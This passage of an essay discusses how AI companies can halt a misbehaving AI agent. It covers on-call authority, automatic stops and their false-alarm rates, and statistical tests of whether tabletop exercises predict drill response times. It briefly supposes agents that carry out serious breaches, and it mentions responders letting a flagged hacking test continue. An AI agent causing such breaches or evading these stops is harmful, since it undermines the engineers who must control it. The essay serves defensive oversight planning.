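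One way around this is to plan when to reconsider. *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of research on giving up goals, describes an experiment in which people planned to reconsider their strategy if they got bad news about their progress. They stayed sensitive to new information about whether to switch strategies. An on-call engineer might plan, "If I decide that an alert is harmless, I will ask someone outside the team to try to prove me wrong." OpenAI's responders might have benefited from a plan like this on 27 June, when they traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. A plan that began "if an agent is dangerous" wouldn't have helped, because they didn't think the agent was dangerous.

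### Authority and automatic stops

A company can also rely less on what people do in the moment. The simplest way is to give on-call engineers written authority to halt an agent without asking anyone, and to promise not to punish them for a reasonable false alarm. This removes the wait for an executive's approval and some of the fear of blame.

The company still has to make sure that someone with the authority is available. In Google's earthquake test, the system for approving internal requests survived, but all the critical approvers were at the disconnected headquarters, and only they could change who the approvers were. An AI company could avoid this by naming deputies in another time zone and checking, without warning, whether they answer the phone.

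Automatic stops, which US agencies already recommend, halt a task without waiting for an engineer to decide. But false alarms limit how widely they can be used. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, two of which involve a serious breach. The monitoring software catches both and wrongly flags only one harmless task in 1,000. It would still stop about 100 harmless tasks a day, so only about 2% of the stops would be justified.

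Whether these false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one stops. If the software pauses a single task for five minutes while someone checks it, the company loses about eight hours of agent time a day, which it might hardly notice among 100,000 tasks. If each false alarm cuts off a customer's payments, the company will turn the software off within a week. Automatic stops therefore suit small steps that are easy to undo. Engineers can be authorized to take larger ones, such as cutting off every copy of an agent. Executives will probably still decide whether to withdraw a model, and exercises predict that decision worst.

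Stopping the agent automatically and asking questions later also changes what people have to justify. An engineer who is unsure will probably leave a running agent alone, but if it has already stopped, they have to sign their name to restart it, so their doubt delays the restart.

People can still override the software, but a company can forecast how often they will by counting last year's overrides, without running a tabletop exercise.

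### A test that an AI company could run

Even with these changes, a company can learn how far to trust its tabletops only by recording predictions and comparing them with what people do later.

Researchers could first choose one action to time and define when the clock starts and stops. For example, the clock could start when the first alert appears in the log and stop when the agent's last credential no longer works. Each team would then hold a tabletop on a scenario that requires this action. Before the discussion, each member would privately write down how many minutes the team would need, and the median answer would be the team's prediction. Someone outside the team would keep the predictions sealed.

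Software can already run much of a tabletop exercise. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that gives the same scenario to up to 100 teams at once and logs when each team reaches each milestone. The researchers used it in 25 exercises with 743 participants, mostly students.

Three to six months after the tabletop, each team would face an unannounced drill with a related but different scenario, at a random hour, possibly at night or on a weekend. Whoever was on call would respond with their usual tools. The organisers would note any changes in staff or software since the tabletop. They could also ask some randomly chosen teams for predictions without holding a tabletop. If those teams responded as quickly in the drill as the others, the tabletop probably hadn't changed performance much.

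Suppose six teams produce these invented results.

| Team | Minutes predicted | Minutes taken in the drill | Taken ÷ predicted | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 30 | 6.0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 12 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 60 | 6.0 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 15 | 24 | 1.6 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 20 | 90 | 4.5 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 30 | 45 | 1.5 | 6 | 4 |

The level error is the geometric mean of the ratios of actual to predicted time. A geometric mean suits ratios better than an ordinary average because it treats taking twice as long and taking half as long as equal and opposite errors. The level error here is 2.9, so the teams typically took about three times as long as they had predicted.

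For the rank prediction, the company can calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a team's two ranks and n is the number of teams. The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/210 = 0.49. A value of 1 would mean that the teams finished in exactly the predicted order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

With six teams, the company would learn more about how optimistic the teams typically are than about how they rank. Standard methods give a plausible range of about 1.4 to 6.0 for the typical ratio, so the teams are almost certainly too optimistic. The plausible range for the correlation is about −0.5 to 0.9, so the tabletop's ranking could be almost anything from misleading to excellent.

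Even a well-measured average ratio can be a poor correction for a single team. If a seventh team promised 10 minutes, the same data would be consistent with an actual time anywhere from 4 minutes to more than 3 hours.

### Why 85 teams

The estimate of about 85 teams for a correlation of 0.3 comes from a standard approximation, where r is the correlation:

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold, which allows a one-in-twenty chance of finding a relationship where none exists. The 0.84 comes from choosing 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a relationship that exists. Arctanh stretches the correlation scale so that random error is about the same size at every point.

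It is reasonable to plan for a correlation of 0.3, since drill scores were only modestly related to real results even on hospital wards. Detecting a correlation of that size takes about 85 teams. The arctanh of 0.3 is about 0.31, and dividing 2.80 by it gives about 9.05. Squaring that gives about 82, and adding 3 gives 85. Spearman's version needs about 90.

Real incidents are too rare to supply these numbers. A company with ten on-call teams, each facing a comparable incident once every five years, would need more than 40 years to collect 85. Nine companies of that size could collect that many from drills in one year.

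The result of a single drill also depends partly on chance, such as who is on call. Suppose half of the variation in drill times is due to chance, and the correlation the company can observe is 0.3. Averaging two drills per team would raise the correlation to about 0.35, and then about 64 teams would be enough. This design needs more drills in total but fewer teams, which might suit an industry with few companies.

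Using drills in place of incidents leaves open whether drills predict incidents. Suppose tabletops have a correlation of 0.5 with drills, and drills have a correlation of 0.5 with incidents. If tabletops provide no information about incidents beyond what drills provide, their correlation with incidents will be only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Companies would therefore still have to time real incidents the same way they time drills, and add them to the records as they occur.

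The avian influenza drills show that organisations can pool results. Kyaw and colleagues used one scenario at all 69 facilities and based the target times on earlier drills. With 69 AI teams, researchers could detect a correlation of about 0.33. But the facilities had agreed to take part, and AI companies that volunteer may likewise be better prepared than those that don't.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the AI security field should work on. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second for importance, and frameworks and playbooks for responding to incidents came third for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that some of its writers work for companies that sell security assessments or monitoring of AI agents. Drill times ought to be easier to share than incident reports because nobody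 has been harmed, though a company might still fear that its slowest time would be used against it in a lawsuit. A trusted outsider could hold the records and publish them without names.

Pooling results from different companies can also produce a misleading correlation. Suppose one company has excellent shutdown tools and another has poor ones. Every team at the first will predict and achieve a short shutdown time, and every team at the second will predict and need a long one. The pooled results would show a strong correlation, even if the tabletop predictions didn't distinguish good teams from bad ones within either company. A regulator could still use that correlation to choose which company to inspect. A security chief deciding which team needs help would need the correlation within the company, and might wait years for enough drills to measure it.
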